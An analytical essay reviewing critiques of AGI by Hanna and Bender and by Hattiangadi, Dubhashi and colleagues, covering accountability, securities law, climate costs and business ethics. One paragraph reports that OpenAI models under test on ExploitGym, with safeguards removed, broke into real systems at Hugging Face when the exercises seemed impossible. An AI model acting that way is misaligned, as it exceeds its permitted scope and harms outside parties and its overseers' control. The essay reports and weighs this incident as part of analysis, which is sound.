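Hanna and Bender think the concept of AGI is so vague that it mainly helps executives escape responsibility. They call claims about it "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". In their view, the promise that a machine will solve everything draws public money away from social services and makes ordinary rules look petty. They advise readers to ask which problems people would rather not discuss when they talk about AGI.

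The advice is useful, but some of their evidence is weak. They object to Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could help with traffic and homelessness in California, but he was talking about generative AI, and his suggestion did not depend on AGI. They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one, so the promises evidently did not persuade many senators. Their description of chatbots as good only at predicting words does not fit systems that write software and prove theorems.

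Their point about accountability is stronger, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft best illustrates it. When AGI affected Microsoft's income, the two companies agreed on a definition, a figure and eventually a panel of outside experts. OpenAI promised the public the benefits of AGI without providing any of these. A company that says its work will benefit everyone could at least state which benefits it expects, by what date, and what it will do if they don't appear.

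Under American law, investors can sue over materially misleading statements in the documents for a company's first public offering, and the protection that established companies have for careful forecasts does not apply. An essay on a chief executive's personal website faces much less scrutiny. Comparing such essays with the offering documents would be a practical test of Hanna and Bender's charge, since a company that promises AGI to the public but describes it to investors as remote would be misleading either the public or its investors.

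Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that the race to build AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. They wrote after many warnings that machines might escape human control within a few years. Those warnings relied partly on a forecast by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that AI research would be fully automated by 2028 and soon lead to superhuman AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that nobody has a precise plan for building AGI, that progress could stall for lack of data, hardware or some discovery in cognitive science, and that a machine's ability to write code is not evidence that it can invent a more capable machine. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AGI catastrophe should be "minuscule".

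Their objections are good reasons to doubt the date of 2028, but they do not support "minuscule". If nobody knows how to build AGI, then nobody knows how far away it is, so estimates should cover a wide range. Their question of why machines should discover what people have not is also weaker than it looks, because AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Whether AI that is good at mathematics is also good at inventing AI is an empirical question, and Epoch AI's tests suggest it may not be.

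Hattiangadi and colleagues are more persuasive about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. It had trained the models to be persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When the exercises seemed impossible, the models broke into real systems. Hattiangadi and colleagues object to the claim that the models "went rogue" because, as Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023, such language shifts blame from people to software. They are right about blame, but a company that cannot contain a persistent program still has a safety problem, whether or not the program intends anything.

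They are most worried about the climate. They expect AI to account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase, while the world needs to cut emissions by 18 per cent before the decade ends. The figure may exaggerate the problem. The International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast of nearly 3 per cent covered only electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy people use, and it included all data centres. Much of that electricity also serves people who use AI today, and would still do so if every company gave up on AGI.

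Hattiangadi and colleagues also hold the dangers of AGI and climate change to different standards of evidence. They reject the prospect of a catastrophe from AGI because nobody can specify each step towards it, but accept, without estimating the size of the effect, that the race to build AGI "could hasten" a climatic tipping point. The difference is partly fair, because scientists have measurements of global warming but none of a superintelligence. That evidence supports acting on AI's emissions now, but it is no reason to neglect the control of AI systems.

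### Judging the pursuit without believing in AGI

Even someone who is certain that AGI will never arrive has reasons to care about the attempt to build it. The attempt still leads to new power stations and lost jobs, and imaginary benefits cannot justify the harm these cause. It also exposes people to financial risk they never chose. Once AI companies sell shares on the stock market, ordinary pension funds will buy them, and a teacher who thinks AGI is nonsense may have part of her retirement savings invested in it.

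One reply is that philosophers who study the pursuit of AGI are doing business ethics, not an ethics of AGI, and should use the established methods of that field. Lying to investors, polluting without permission and underpaying workers are wrong in any industry. When Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, promised a machine that could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, a court convicted her of defrauding investors under ordinary law, and no special ethics of blood testing was needed to judge what she did.

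The reply is correct about much of the subject and a useful warning against inventing new principles where existing ones are enough. But the Theranos jury had to hear what the company's blood-testing machine could and could not do. Similarly, judging whether an executive's promise of AGI is honest requires some view of what AGI means and how likely it is, which an expert in corporate law cannot supply alone.

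Business ethics also offers little guidance on a company that keeps its promise. Holmes did wrong because her machine did not work, so her case does not address many people's objection to AGI, which is that it might work. Even if a regulator established that an AI company had been honest with its investors, paid its data labellers well and bought clean electricity, the regulator would still have to consider whether anyone should build a machine meant to do most people's jobs.
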